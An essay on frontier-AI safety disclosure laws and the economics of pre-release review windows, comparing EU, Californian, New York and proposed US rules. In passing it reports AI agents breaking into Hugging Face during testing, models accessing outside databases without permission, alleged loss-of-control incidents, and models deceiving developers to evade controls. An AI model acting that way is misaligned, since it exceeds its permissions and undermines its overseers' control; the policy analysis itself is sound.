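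The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The auditor couldn't have a financial stake in the developer, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. "Very large" developers, those with over $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't edit it first.

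A verifier would have to report at least every six months, regardless of the release schedule, so a developer could launch a new model the week after one report and nearly half a year before the next. The under secretary could order an assessment at any time, and the verifier would have to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that new information, new abilities or changes to a model had invalidated an earlier finding. But the seven days would start only when the verifier reached that conclusion, so the extra report could still arrive after the launch.

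In Europe, the AI Office reads the filings itself, with help from independent experts. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June. Even a complete model report is of little use if the office has nobody free to read it. When the Code came out, its drafters urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

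### What requires a new filing

Developers change models after launch, so a report on the May version may not describe the one on sale in August. The Code requires an update when a developer has reason to believe that its original justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident or near miss, and the discovery that a test was unreliable. For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report every six months unless nothing has changed or it will release a better model in less than a month.

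If the developer makes the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report, and can again ask for up to 15. So the AI Office may learn of an upgrade after the public has started using it.

American texts rely on the word "substantial". The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as publishing its weights, that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Each developer would describe in its own framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. A company that wanted to avoid the requirement could describe one large upgrade as several small ones. Much would depend on the criteria that the under secretary would have to write within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

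Incidents have separate deadlines.

| Text | Time allowed for reporting |
|---|---|
| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
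| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days |

How a law defines an incident can matter more than its reporting deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so that provision wouldn't have required a report. Another provision, however, covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control of such model" without mentioning injury. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model.

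### Use inside the company

The Code's reporting duty starts when a model goes on the market. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models. But a developer may use a model for months before selling it, or never sell it, and a model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger a report. Signatories must still run lighter tests throughout development.

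SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise for California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months, "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its own use of its frontier models. The developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The FRONTIER Act copies the clause but requires the under secretary to agree to the schedule.

If the imagined developer whose staff began using a new model in mid-March had sent its last summary on March 1, the next would be due on June 1, after the model's public launch in May. The state can learn from quarterly summaries how a company generally manages internal risks, but they are too infrequent to warn of a particular one. The word "any" also limits what the state learns, because a company that assessed little would have little to summarise.

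The FRONTIER Act would extend the work of its licensed verifiers to internal use and let the secretary of commerce suspend that use in an emergency. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is working on a version that adds disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors.

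### The laws compared

| Law | Whom it covers | Before release | At release | Internal use | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Full risk assessment, usually with outside evaluators | Confidential model report, up to 15 business days late with permission | Described in the model report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
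| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million of revenue | No filing on the model | Public report with summaries of risk assessments | Summary every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Much as SB 53 | Much as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
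| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifiers and auditors | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | No duty on developers | No fine for withholding evidence |
| China's interim measures | Public services that could sway opinion | Safety assessment and registration | Nothing further | Not covered | Set by other laws; authorities can also suspend a service |

The fines differ even more than they appear to in the table. For a company with €20 billion of turnover, the EU's maximum would be €600 million. The FRONTIER Act has the same $1 million limit as SB 53 but counts each day as a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million.

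*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes Illinois SB 315 and the New York law as inspired by SB 53.

### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* came out in November 2026, a little over a year after California passed SB 53. It presents the law as an answer to a dilemma. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, society may suffer harm they could have prevented. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that lawmakers can use it to write better rules later.

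The year's events gave plenty of reasons to want such evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors note that models found and exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission, dangers that had been hypothetical. But they say California is still at the start of putting the law into practice and has to decide which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. They also say the state needs to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. California's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a loss of control, and SB 53 may not have required the company to report those that injured nobody.

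The authors know SB 53 well, and some are close to the parties. One now works at the state office that receives reports under the law and another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. Their report is a guide to carrying out the law. It doesn't measure whether SB 53 has made any model safer, and one year of launch-day summaries couldn't show that. The clearest effect so far is that other legislatures have copied the law.

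### A national duty, or fifty

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On November 19, Trahan proposed changing the bill to set a federal minimum instead, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, had not agreed to the changes.

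Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. President Trump could veto a bill he considered too strict, and his administration has opposed similar state rules.

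In February 2026, the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called the bill "unfixable". The Republican-sponsored bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large developers. It had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 had already directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

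Britain imposes no duty of either kind, though *Guardrails for growth*, by a parliamentary committee, calls for ministers to set the limits on acceptable risk.

### Objections to a mandate

The administration's preference for one national rule has industry support. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that conflicting state laws burden companies and could drive smaller ones out of some states. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers gave the example of laws that require websites to verify ages and laws that restrict the data they need to do it.

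That difficulty is real, but it matters less for safety disclosure. SB 53 and the Utah bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and small businesses don't train models of this size. Both also set a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter, but a company can meet all three states' deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. State laws could still diverge, and if fifty states each defined an incident differently, developers would have to spend time before the deadline checking each definition.

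The association also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is no reason to think that requiring safety reports from a handful of large developers would noticeably slow adoption.

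Opponents reply that the administration is trying to do by order what requires a statute from Congress. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no power to cancel state laws. The courts have not settled the matter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any judge ruled on the suits against it. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objects to even a temporary freeze on state laws, arguing that three years is a very long time in AI.

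Developers who publish their models' weights have a different complaint. Meta, which built its reputation in AI on such models, refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Some of the Code's duties are hard for these developers to meet. A signatory must update its report if people start using the model in materially different ways, but a developer whose model runs on other people's computers may never find out. Monitoring requests and limiting access to vetted users are also hard once anyone can download the weights.

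The Code does let small and medium-sized companies file less detailed reports. It also exempts a model from the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker one. But the main reply is that published weights can't be recalled, so evidence that arrives three weeks after release is too late to be much use. That is a reason to ask developers who publish weights for their evidence earlier.

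The strongest objection to the laws as written is that they may require documents without changing any decision. The American laws are also more likely than the Code to discourage testing, because they let developers choose which tests to run. And they let a developer file on the day of launch, when it has already told its customers about the release and has the most to lose from a delay.

A mandate still removes a disadvantage of voluntary disclosure, which is that a developer that publishes a damaging result risks losing customers to a rival that kept quiet. It also makes omissions easier to interpret. If the law requires every large developer to report its biological tests and one report has no biology section, the regulator knows that the company either broke its promise to test or broke the law on reporting, and can ask which.

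## Setting the length of the review before release

If a law requires developers to file their safety evidence before release, someone has to decide how many days before. Testing a model for longer can reveal more of its dangers, but it also keeps a useful product from people who want it. The review window should end when the loss from another day of delay would outweigh the benefit of another day of testing.

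### What a month of testing is worth

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe. An unsafe model would cause $20 billion of harm, while a safe one is worth $1 billion to its developer and users together. Each day of delay costs them $10 million. A 30-day test catches 60% of unsafe models and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. (These figures are invented.)

Compared with releasing the model at once, the test

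- avoids harm worth 5% × 60% × $20 billion = $600 million,
- loses 95% × 10% × $1 billion = $95 million by stopping safe models,
- costs 30 × $10 million = $300 million in delay.

A one-month test has a net gain of $205 million. A 60-day test that catches 75% of unsafe models, and stops as many safe ones as the one-month test, has a net gain of only $55 million. The second month avoids another $150 million of harm but costs another $300 million.

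For a developer that bears only $2 billion of the harm, the 30-day test saves $60 million and costs $395 million, a net loss of $335 million. Even if delay cost nothing, the developer would lose $35 million by testing, because the test stops too many safe models.

The best window depends heavily on the prior.

| Chance that the model is unsafe | Net gain from 30 days | Net gain from 60 days |
|---|---|---|
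| 2% | −$158 million | −$398 million |
| 5% | $205 million | $55 million |
| 10% | $810 million | $810 million |
| 20% | $2,020 million | $2,320 million |

A single review period for all releases would be too long for a small update to a familiar model and too short for a model with a worrying new ability.

The cost of delay matters as much, and the regulator has to rely for much of its information about that cost on the developer, which has a reason to exaggerate. With a 5% chance of danger, the two windows are equally good if delay costs $5 million a day, and neither is worthwhile above about $17 million a day. Some of the developer's losses aren't losses to society, because customers who can't buy its model may buy a rival's instead. The regulator should leave out those sales and count what customers lose by waiting.

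The regulator should also use the results of the first month to decide whether to require a second. Of 1,000 such models, 875 pass the 30-day test, and 20 of those are unsafe. Testing the models that passed for another month would prevent about $171 million of harm per model but cost $300 million per model. Of the 125 models that fail, 95 are safe. If another month of testing could reliably identify the safe ones, it would save $95 billion of value, and the delay would cost $37.5 billion. A law could therefore set a short review period and let the regulator extend it after a bad result.

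### A standard fixed in advance

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when a single decision-maker should stop collecting evidence. The decision-maker approves the product once the probability that it is safe rises to an upper cutoff, rejects it once that probability falls to a lower cutoff, and keeps testing in between.

With AI, the party that pays for the tests usually isn't the one that decides. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, split Wald's problem between two players, with drug approval as their main example. The company pays for the research, can give up at any time, and earns the same from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator sees the results as they arrive and decides whether to approve the product. Both the company and the regulator lose from delay.

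A stricter regulator makes the developer give up sooner. Suppose early tests have lowered the probability that a model is safe to 40%, approval is worth $100 million to the developer, and the regulator approves models that are at least 80% likely to be safe. If testing continues until each model either reaches 80% or proves to be dangerous, 50 out of 100 such models will be approved, including all 40 safe ones and 10 dangerous ones. The developer therefore has a 50% chance of approval and will pay up to $50 million for further tests. If the regulator requires 95%, only about 42 models can be approved, and the developer will pay up to $42 million. If further tests cost $45 million, the developer would run them under the 80% standard but abandon the model under the 95% standard, even though the model might be safe.

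Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control.

| What the regulator can do | Standard for approval | When the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse a single application | Lowest | Latest |
| Fix a standard in advance | In between | In between |
| Keep asking for more tests | Highest | Earliest |

Under the arrangement in the top row, the developer stops testing as soon as the regulator would rather approve than refuse. In the $20 billion example, this happens once the model is at least 95.2% likely to be safe (20 ÷ 21), slightly above the untested model's 95%.

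Both the regulator and the developer do worse when the regulator can keep asking for more tests than when it fixes its standard in advance. The regulator gets the information without paying for it, so it is tempted to ask for too much, and the developer gives up early because it expects this. If the regulator announces a more lenient standard at the start, the developer runs more tests. But once the developer has run them, the regulator would like to raise the standard again. Writing the standard and the review window into law would make that harder.

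The comparison between the top two rows is less encouraging for regulators. If research and delay cost nothing, a standard fixed in advance always leads to the right decision. If either is costly enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better when the company controls the testing and the regulator can only accept or refuse. This result could apply to a big AI developer, because its direct testing costs are small but delay is expensive.

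The result doesn't support letting developers release whatever they like, though, because the regulator in this model can refuse a product even under developer control. California's SB 53 doesn't provide that power. The result also depends on the regulator ignoring the company's costs and profits. A regulator that counted everyone's gains and losses, as in the $20 billion example, would have less reason to demand too much.

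### Easier standards and fast tracks

Henry and Ottaviani's regulator can't change its standard in response to results. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, lets the regulator do so and finds that the best standard falls as bad evidence accumulates. The regulator holds the standard steady until the results are so poor that the company is about to quit. It then lowers the standard just enough to keep the company testing, and lowers it again if the results reach a new low. The regulator never raises the standard, and if the evidence gets bad enough, it lets the company quit.

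The regulator does this because a company that quits produces no more evidence, and the product might still turn out to be good. But this makes products that take longer to test more likely to be wrongly approved. For AI, it would mean applying the easiest standard to the models with the worst early results. A regulator with a testing duty can do better by ordering the remaining tests instead of coaxing the developer to run them.

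McClellan's other main result is more useful for AI. Suppose each developer privately knows how confident it should be in its model, and the regulator wants to approve good models quickly. If the regulator just asked, every developer would claim to be confident. The regulator can instead offer a fast track with a lower approval standard that jumps above the ordinary standard if the results turn out badly.

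An example with days instead of standards shows why this works. The ordinary review takes 60 days. The fast track takes 30 days if the model passes and 120 if it doesn't. A developer with a 90% chance of passing expects the fast track to take 39 days, so it chooses the fast track. A developer with a 50% chance expects it to take 75 days, so it chooses the ordinary review. The regulator can tell from each developer's choice how confident it is, without relying on its claims.

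Both schemes need a regulator that keeps its promises and can see all the results. McClellan argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make credible promises because it handles so many drugs, and that it could require companies to register their trials in advance. An AI regulator that reviews a few major models a year has less reputation to lose by breaking a promise. If developers can run secret tests, they can find out whether they would pass before choosing a track.

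### A limited release as part of the review

Laboratory tests miss some problems that appear when the public uses a model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, preprint) proposes a two-stage review to address this. In the first stage, the regulator permits a full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it limits the model to a test group. In the second stage, the regulator uses the test results to decide whether to approve a full release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

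Their model gives a formula for the size of the group. The chance of learning how harmful the AI model is rises with the number of test users, but each extra user adds less. In one version, the chance is √(m ÷ k), where m is the number of test users and k is the number that would guarantee an answer. The best size is then

m = k × (V × N ÷ 2k)²,

up to a maximum of k. N is the number of potential users. V is the expected future gain per potential user from knowing the answer, divided by the expected net harm per test user now.

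If N is 100 million, k is 10 million and V is 0.1, the test group should have 2.5 million users, which gives a 50% chance of an answer. A developer would choose a bigger group because it ignores most of the harm to others and tends to be optimistic about the rest. If it estimated V at 0.15, it would choose 5.6 million users.

Guerreiro and colleagues show that the approach economists usually prefer, taxing harm and letting companies decide how careful to be, fails when developers and regulators honestly disagree about the risk. Suppose a developer must pay for all the harm its model does, but thinks the chance of a $20 billion disaster is 1% instead of 5%. It estimates that the 30-day test from the earlier example would avoid $120 million of harm, block $99 million worth of safe models and cost $300 million in delay. It therefore expects to lose $279 million by testing and releases the model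 at once, even with unlimited liability.

Charging the developer in advance for the harm that the regulator expects also fails, because the correct tax depends on what the developer believes, which the regulator can't observe. Suppose the regulator expects a release to cost the public $900 million and the developer $100 million, perhaps through damage to the developer's own systems. A developer that agreed with this estimate would need to pay a tax of $900 million to take the full $1 billion into account. A more optimistic developer that expected to lose only $20 million would need to pay $980 million. If the regulator asked developers what they expected to lose, the optimistic one would say $100 million and save $80 million in tax.

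In the first stage, the tax would also have to correct for the developer's optimism about what the test will show. A uniform tax could be right on average, but some developers would test on too many people and others on too few. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer believes. It also works even if the developer couldn't afford to pay for a disaster.

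Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so an overly pessimistic regulator would get the limit it wanted and still make society worse off. They also assume that harm is proportional to the number of users. That may be reasonable for misinformation, but one user could be enough for a biological attack, so the regulator would need to choose who joins the test group as well as how many people join. They also assume that everyone sees the test results, which might not happen without a disclosure duty.

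The second stage is worth little if the developer can't withdraw the model. For irreversible releases, the policy reduces to permitting only those whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights could still run the first stage on its own computers and publish the weights only after approval.

### Old evidence and late filings

A review window also lets developers choose when to hand over each result. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, study someone who receives, at a random time, one piece of evidence about a changing situation and can disclose it then or later. This person wants the audience to believe the situation is good for as long as possible.

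AI systems change too, as developers retrain them and attackers find new ways past their safeguards. Suppose a safe system has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe each month, and never becomes safe again. A system that passed a test in March then has an 81% chance (0.9²) of still being safe in May. A regulator that sees the test date can calculate this. If the result is undated and the regulator expects developers to file good results immediately, it will take a pass filed in May as proof that the system is safe in May. The developer therefore gains by holding the March result until May, when it can be more useful.

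Kolb and Zhou find that when evidence carries a verifiable date, the holder discloses good news at once, because delay can't make it look fresh. Dates can also lead a developer to disclose bad news if problems sometimes get fixed. The developer can show that a failure happened months ago, so the regulator allows for the chance that the system has improved. Without a date, the regulator might think the failure was recent, so the developer may withhold it for a long time or forever.

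Every result in a filing should carry a date and identify the model version, which is easy to do, and the regulator should be able to check both against the developer's logs. Dates also help with the stopping rules. Henry and Ottaviani note that their conclusions still hold if the company sees the research results privately and discloses them later, provided it can prove them and the regulator knows how long the research lasted.

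A developer could also file an important result on the last day of the window, when nobody has time to examine it. Kolb and Zhou cite a 2014 paper by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz in which audiences interpret the same facts more favourably when they are disclosed later. A law could remove much of the advantage of filing late by starting the window only when the filing is complete, and by adding days for any significant result that arrives afterwards.

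Under rolling submission, the developer hands over evidence as it produces it, which can shorten the delay without shortening the test. If 20 days of the 30-day test overlap with the developer's own work on safeguards, the review delays the launch by only 10 days, and the net gain rises from $205 million to $405 million. But results from testing an unfinished version may not apply to the final one. Capability tests can probably start early, while safeguard tests have to wait until the safeguards exist.

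*Certified Safe* (2024) takes this idea further and proposes a process based on how American regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on the requirements for release and on experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer would run those experiments after training, so the regulator wouldn't have to spend the final review deciding what to test. The regulator would also learn about the model before internal deployment, whereas a review window that starts when the developer wants to launch is too late for that.

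### When a rival may release first

The calculations so far assume that the developer has no competitors. If a rival can release an equally dangerous model without a review, stopping the first model may not prevent the harm. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the harm happens anyway in the $20 billion example. The 30-day test then avoids $360 million of harm instead of $600 million and loses $35 million overall. It breaks even when the chance is about 34%. This is a strong reason to apply the same window to every developer with a comparable model, including foreign developers that want to sell in the same market.

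Competition also makes developers release earlier. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two companies whose products get better and safer with time, but the first to launch gets more of the market. Each would like to wait but launches early because the other might launch first.

Competition can make companies launch much earlier. Suppose a model reaches 63% of its potential quality after a year of development, the first company to launch gets 60% of the market, and future profits lose value at 10% a year. Under Qi's equations, a company without rivals would launch after about 29 months, when its model had reached 91% of its potential. Two competing companies would launch after less than nine months, at 51%. Qi also argues that more competitors make the race worse.

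Qi finds that a minimum safety standard can fix the timing, but that a compulsory waiting period backfires. In Qi's model, the waiting period starts when the developer declares its AI system finished and freezes it, and nobody learns anything during the wait. Qi concludes that companies would freeze their systems earlier to keep the same launch date. In the paper's example, a three-month wait would cut quality from 51% of its potential to 37%.

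That conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the assumptions. If both companies must wait three months after freezing their models, the wait reduces the value of going first and of going second by the same proportion. Neither has a new reason to freeze its model earlier, so both should freeze when they would have anyway and launch models of the same quality three months later. The preprint describes itself as "preliminary and incomplete".

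The danger is more plausible when something else fixes the launch date, such as a promise to a big customer. If the imagined developer that finished training in March had to launch by the end of May, it would have to file by the end of March to meet a 60-day window, before it added its safeguards in April. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers improve safeguards during the review, as long as they repeated the affected tests.

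Even if the waiting period did no harm, Qi would be right that waiting alone doesn't make a model safer. The developer has to use the time for testing or something else that reduces risk. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer whose model can find flaws in software. The developer can give defenders the model some weeks before the public, so that they can repair flaws before attackers get the same tool.

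Defenders need a head start because their job has more steps. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues estimate how likely each step is to succeed in a week with different models. By their estimates, an attacker with Claude Mythos Preview needs about 7 weeks on average, and a defender with the same model needs about 10 to ship a repair. An attacker with the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12, so a defender who gets Mythos Preview first can usually ship in time. Users then take up to 9 more weeks to install the repair.

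In the main calculation, which considers two software flaws, the best head start to give defenders with Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. This lowers the attack rate from 0.34 per week, when everyone gets the model at once, to 0.27. Giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't help defenders much, because attackers speed up too. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

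The figure of 24 weeks is much less reliable than the argument for a head start. The success rates come from five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start falls to 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also chose the penalty for delay from a range in which the best head start is neither zero nor unlimited. They don't account for a rival, which could release a similar model to everyone in, say, week three and end the defenders' advantage.

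### What happened with drug deadlines

According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 US law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Reviews often took much longer, and in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions.

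In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched up in the two months before a review deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need the FDA's most serious warning. The estimated differences were large but imprecise, because few drugs leave the market for safety reasons.

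FDA officials disputed the data and the conclusion in the same journal. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some of their data but defended their main finding. In 2012, Carpenter and a different group of co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

Deadlines may have caused those problems by making reviewers rush. But reviewers may also take longest over drugs with ambiguous evidence, and those drugs would be riskier even without a deadline. In McClellan's model, long testing and wrong approvals can be linked even when nobody rushes. The studies are a good reason to worry about deadlines, but they don't show how much harm an AI deadline would do.

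Companies finish the main drug trials before the FDA starts its review, so a deadline mostly limits the time for reading and discussion. An AI review window might have to include the tests themselves, so a short one would reduce both the amount of evidence and the care reviewers take in assessing it. But many AI tests can run at the same time on more computers, while a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. A regulator with a bigger budget can therefore shorten the AI review window without losing as much evidence.

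A developer can withdraw a model within hours unless it has published the weights, so mistakenly approving a model may do less harm than mistakenly approving a drug, which patients may already have at home when the mistake is discovered. But an AI regulator would approve few major models a year, so it might take decades to collect enough data to tell whether approvals made near the deadline were worse than others.

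The law also has to specify what happens if the window ends without a decision. With automatic release, an understaffed regulator will let some models through before finishing its review, while automatic refusal lets a regulator that fears blame block a model by doing nothing. In the $20 billion example, releasing the untested model has an expected value of −$50 million (95% × $1 billion − 5% × $20 billion), so automatic refusal is slightly better. If the chance of danger were 2% instead, release would be worth $580 million, and automatic refusal would give that up only because the regulator was busy.

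## Negotiating over release when evidence can be withheld

During a review, the developer and the regulator can bargain over the terms of release, such as how many people may use the model, which features stay switched off and how closely the developer monitors accounts. Either side may withhold evidence it finds that would help the other. Each knows the other could be doing this, so the regulator is suspicious even of a developer that has nothing to hide.

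In *Persuasion and Pricing* (2016), Eső and Wallace worked out how such suspicion affects when two parties agree and on what terms. The *Economic Journal* published the work as *Bargaining with Hard Evidence* (2019). Their example is a sale, and the argument is easiest to follow in those terms before it is applied to a developer and a regulator.

### A sale in which both sides can hide proof

A seller has one item, which is either valuable or worthless. A valuable item is worth 1 to the buyer and a smaller amount, v, to the seller if it goes unsold. A worthless item is worth 0 to both. At first neither side knows which it is, and both share a prior probability σ that it is valuable.

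They have a limited window of time, T, in which to trade. In each round:

1. Either side may happen to find conclusive proof of what the item is worth. The seller finds it at a rate r_S and the buyer at a rate r_B.
2. Both decide whether to disclose what they have found. Neither can prove that it has found nothing.
3. The seller names a price. If the buyer refuses, they go on to the next round, and if the window closes without a sale, the seller keeps the item.

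Each side discloses only the proof that helps it.

| Who finds proof | Proof that the item is valuable | Proof that it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Discloses it and sells at a price of 1 | Hides it |
| Buyer | Hides it and hopes for a low price | Discloses it, and the price falls to 0 |

In a Roald Dahl story that inspired Eső and Wallace, the buyer is an antiques dealer who recognises a priceless commode in a farmhouse and persuades the owners that it is junk.

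The seller can set a high price, which only a buyer who has secretly learned that the item is valuable will accept. Eső and Wallace call this skimming. The seller can instead set a lower price that any buyer will accept, which leads to a settlement, an agreement reached without either side proving the facts.

### Where the two curves meet

The longer the seller goes without proving that the item is valuable, the more the buyer suspects that it isn't. A seller with a valuable item would probably have found proof by now and shown it, while a seller with a worthless one stays silent whatever happens. By Bayes' rule, a buyer who has found nothing believes after time t that the item is valuable with probability

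β(t) = σ ÷ (σ + (1 − σ)e^(r_S t)).

This is also the most that the buyer would pay if no later settlement were in prospect.

The seller compares that price with the value of holding out for proof until the window closes. If nobody minds delay, the value to a seller who has found nothing is

V(t) = σ × [1 − (1 − v)e^(−(r_S + r_B)(T − t))].

The exponential term is the chance that neither side finds proof in the time left. If one of them does and the item is valuable, the seller gets 1. If neither does, the seller is left with an item worth σv on average. When delay is costly, at a discount rate ρ, the general formula is

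V(t) = σλ(1 − E) + σvE,

where E = e^(−(r_S + r_B + ρ)(T − t)) and λ = (r_S + r_B) ÷ (r_S + r_B + ρ).

The settlement date is the last moment at which β(t) is at least as high as V(t). After that, the buyer's offer is less than what the seller would give up by settling.

In Eső and Wallace's own example, the prior and v are both 0.5, each side finds proof at a rate of 0.05, delay costs nothing and the window is 22. They don't name a unit of time, but if the unit is a week, each side has roughly a 5% chance of finding proof each week. The table gives values calculated from the two formulas.

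| Week | Buyer's belief, β | Seller's value of holding out, V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The curves cross at about week 3, so if nobody has proved anything by then, the two sides settle at a price of about 0.46. Until then the seller asks for slightly more, starting at about 0.54, in case the buyer secretly knows that the item is valuable. (At week 22 the buyer's belief is a hair below the seller's value, which turns out to matter a great deal.)

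The buyer and seller don't settle on the first day because they disagree about how much waiting is worth. A seller who has found nothing knows it isn't hiding anything, so it still thinks the item has a 50% chance of being valuable. The buyer can't rule out that the seller is hiding something, so it is more pessimistic. In week 1, waiting for the week-3 deal works out to be worth 0.466 to the seller, but the buyer would pay only 0.465 to settle immediately.

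### What brings agreement forward or puts it off

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. The first row comes from Eső and Wallace, and the others are calculations from their formulas.

| Version of the example | Settlement, in weeks | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with a window of 22 | 3 | 0.46 |
| Window of 30 | 1.1 | 0.49 |
| Window of 21 | 21 | 0.26 |
| Seller finds proof twice as fast | 0.4 | 0.49 |
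| Buyer finds proof twice as fast | 0.8 | 0.49 |
| Unsold valuable item worth 0.6 to the seller | 2.2 | 0.47 |

A longer window leads to an earlier settlement because it gives the seller more chances to find proof. The seller then gains more by holding out and will settle only for a better price, which the buyer will pay only early on, before the seller's silence has made the item seem much less valuable. The seller also gains more by holding out when the buyer finds proof faster, since a buyer who secretly knows that the item is valuable will accept a high price, so settlement again comes earlier. Finding proof faster gives the seller two reasons to settle early, because it raises the gain from holding out and makes silence look worse sooner.

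Shortening the window from 22 weeks to 21 postpones the settlement by 18 weeks. The seller holds out after the settlement date only if it would rather keep the item at the deadline than sell at the price the buyer would then pay. Eső and Wallace show that this requires

T > (1 ÷ r_S) × ln[(1 − σv) ÷ ((1 − σ)v)],

which in the example is 20 × ln 3, or about 21.97 weeks. With 22 weeks, the buyer's belief falls just too low for a deal at the deadline, and week 3 is the last chance. With 21 weeks, the buyer would still pay 0.26 on the last day for an item that is worth 0.25 to the seller on average. Both sides know that this deal is coming, so they wait for it. A jump that large from such a small change is a good reason not to read exact dates off the formulas.

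A higher prior delays agreement because an initially optimistic buyer takes longer to be discouraged by silence. Impatience can also delay agreement, because an impatient seller gains less by holding out. The last moment when settling is better than holding out therefore comes later, when the price is lower.

That holds only if the seller is patient enough to wait. In the original example, waiting from week 1 to week 3 gains the seller about 0.001, so losing even 0.5% of the price per week would eliminate the gain.

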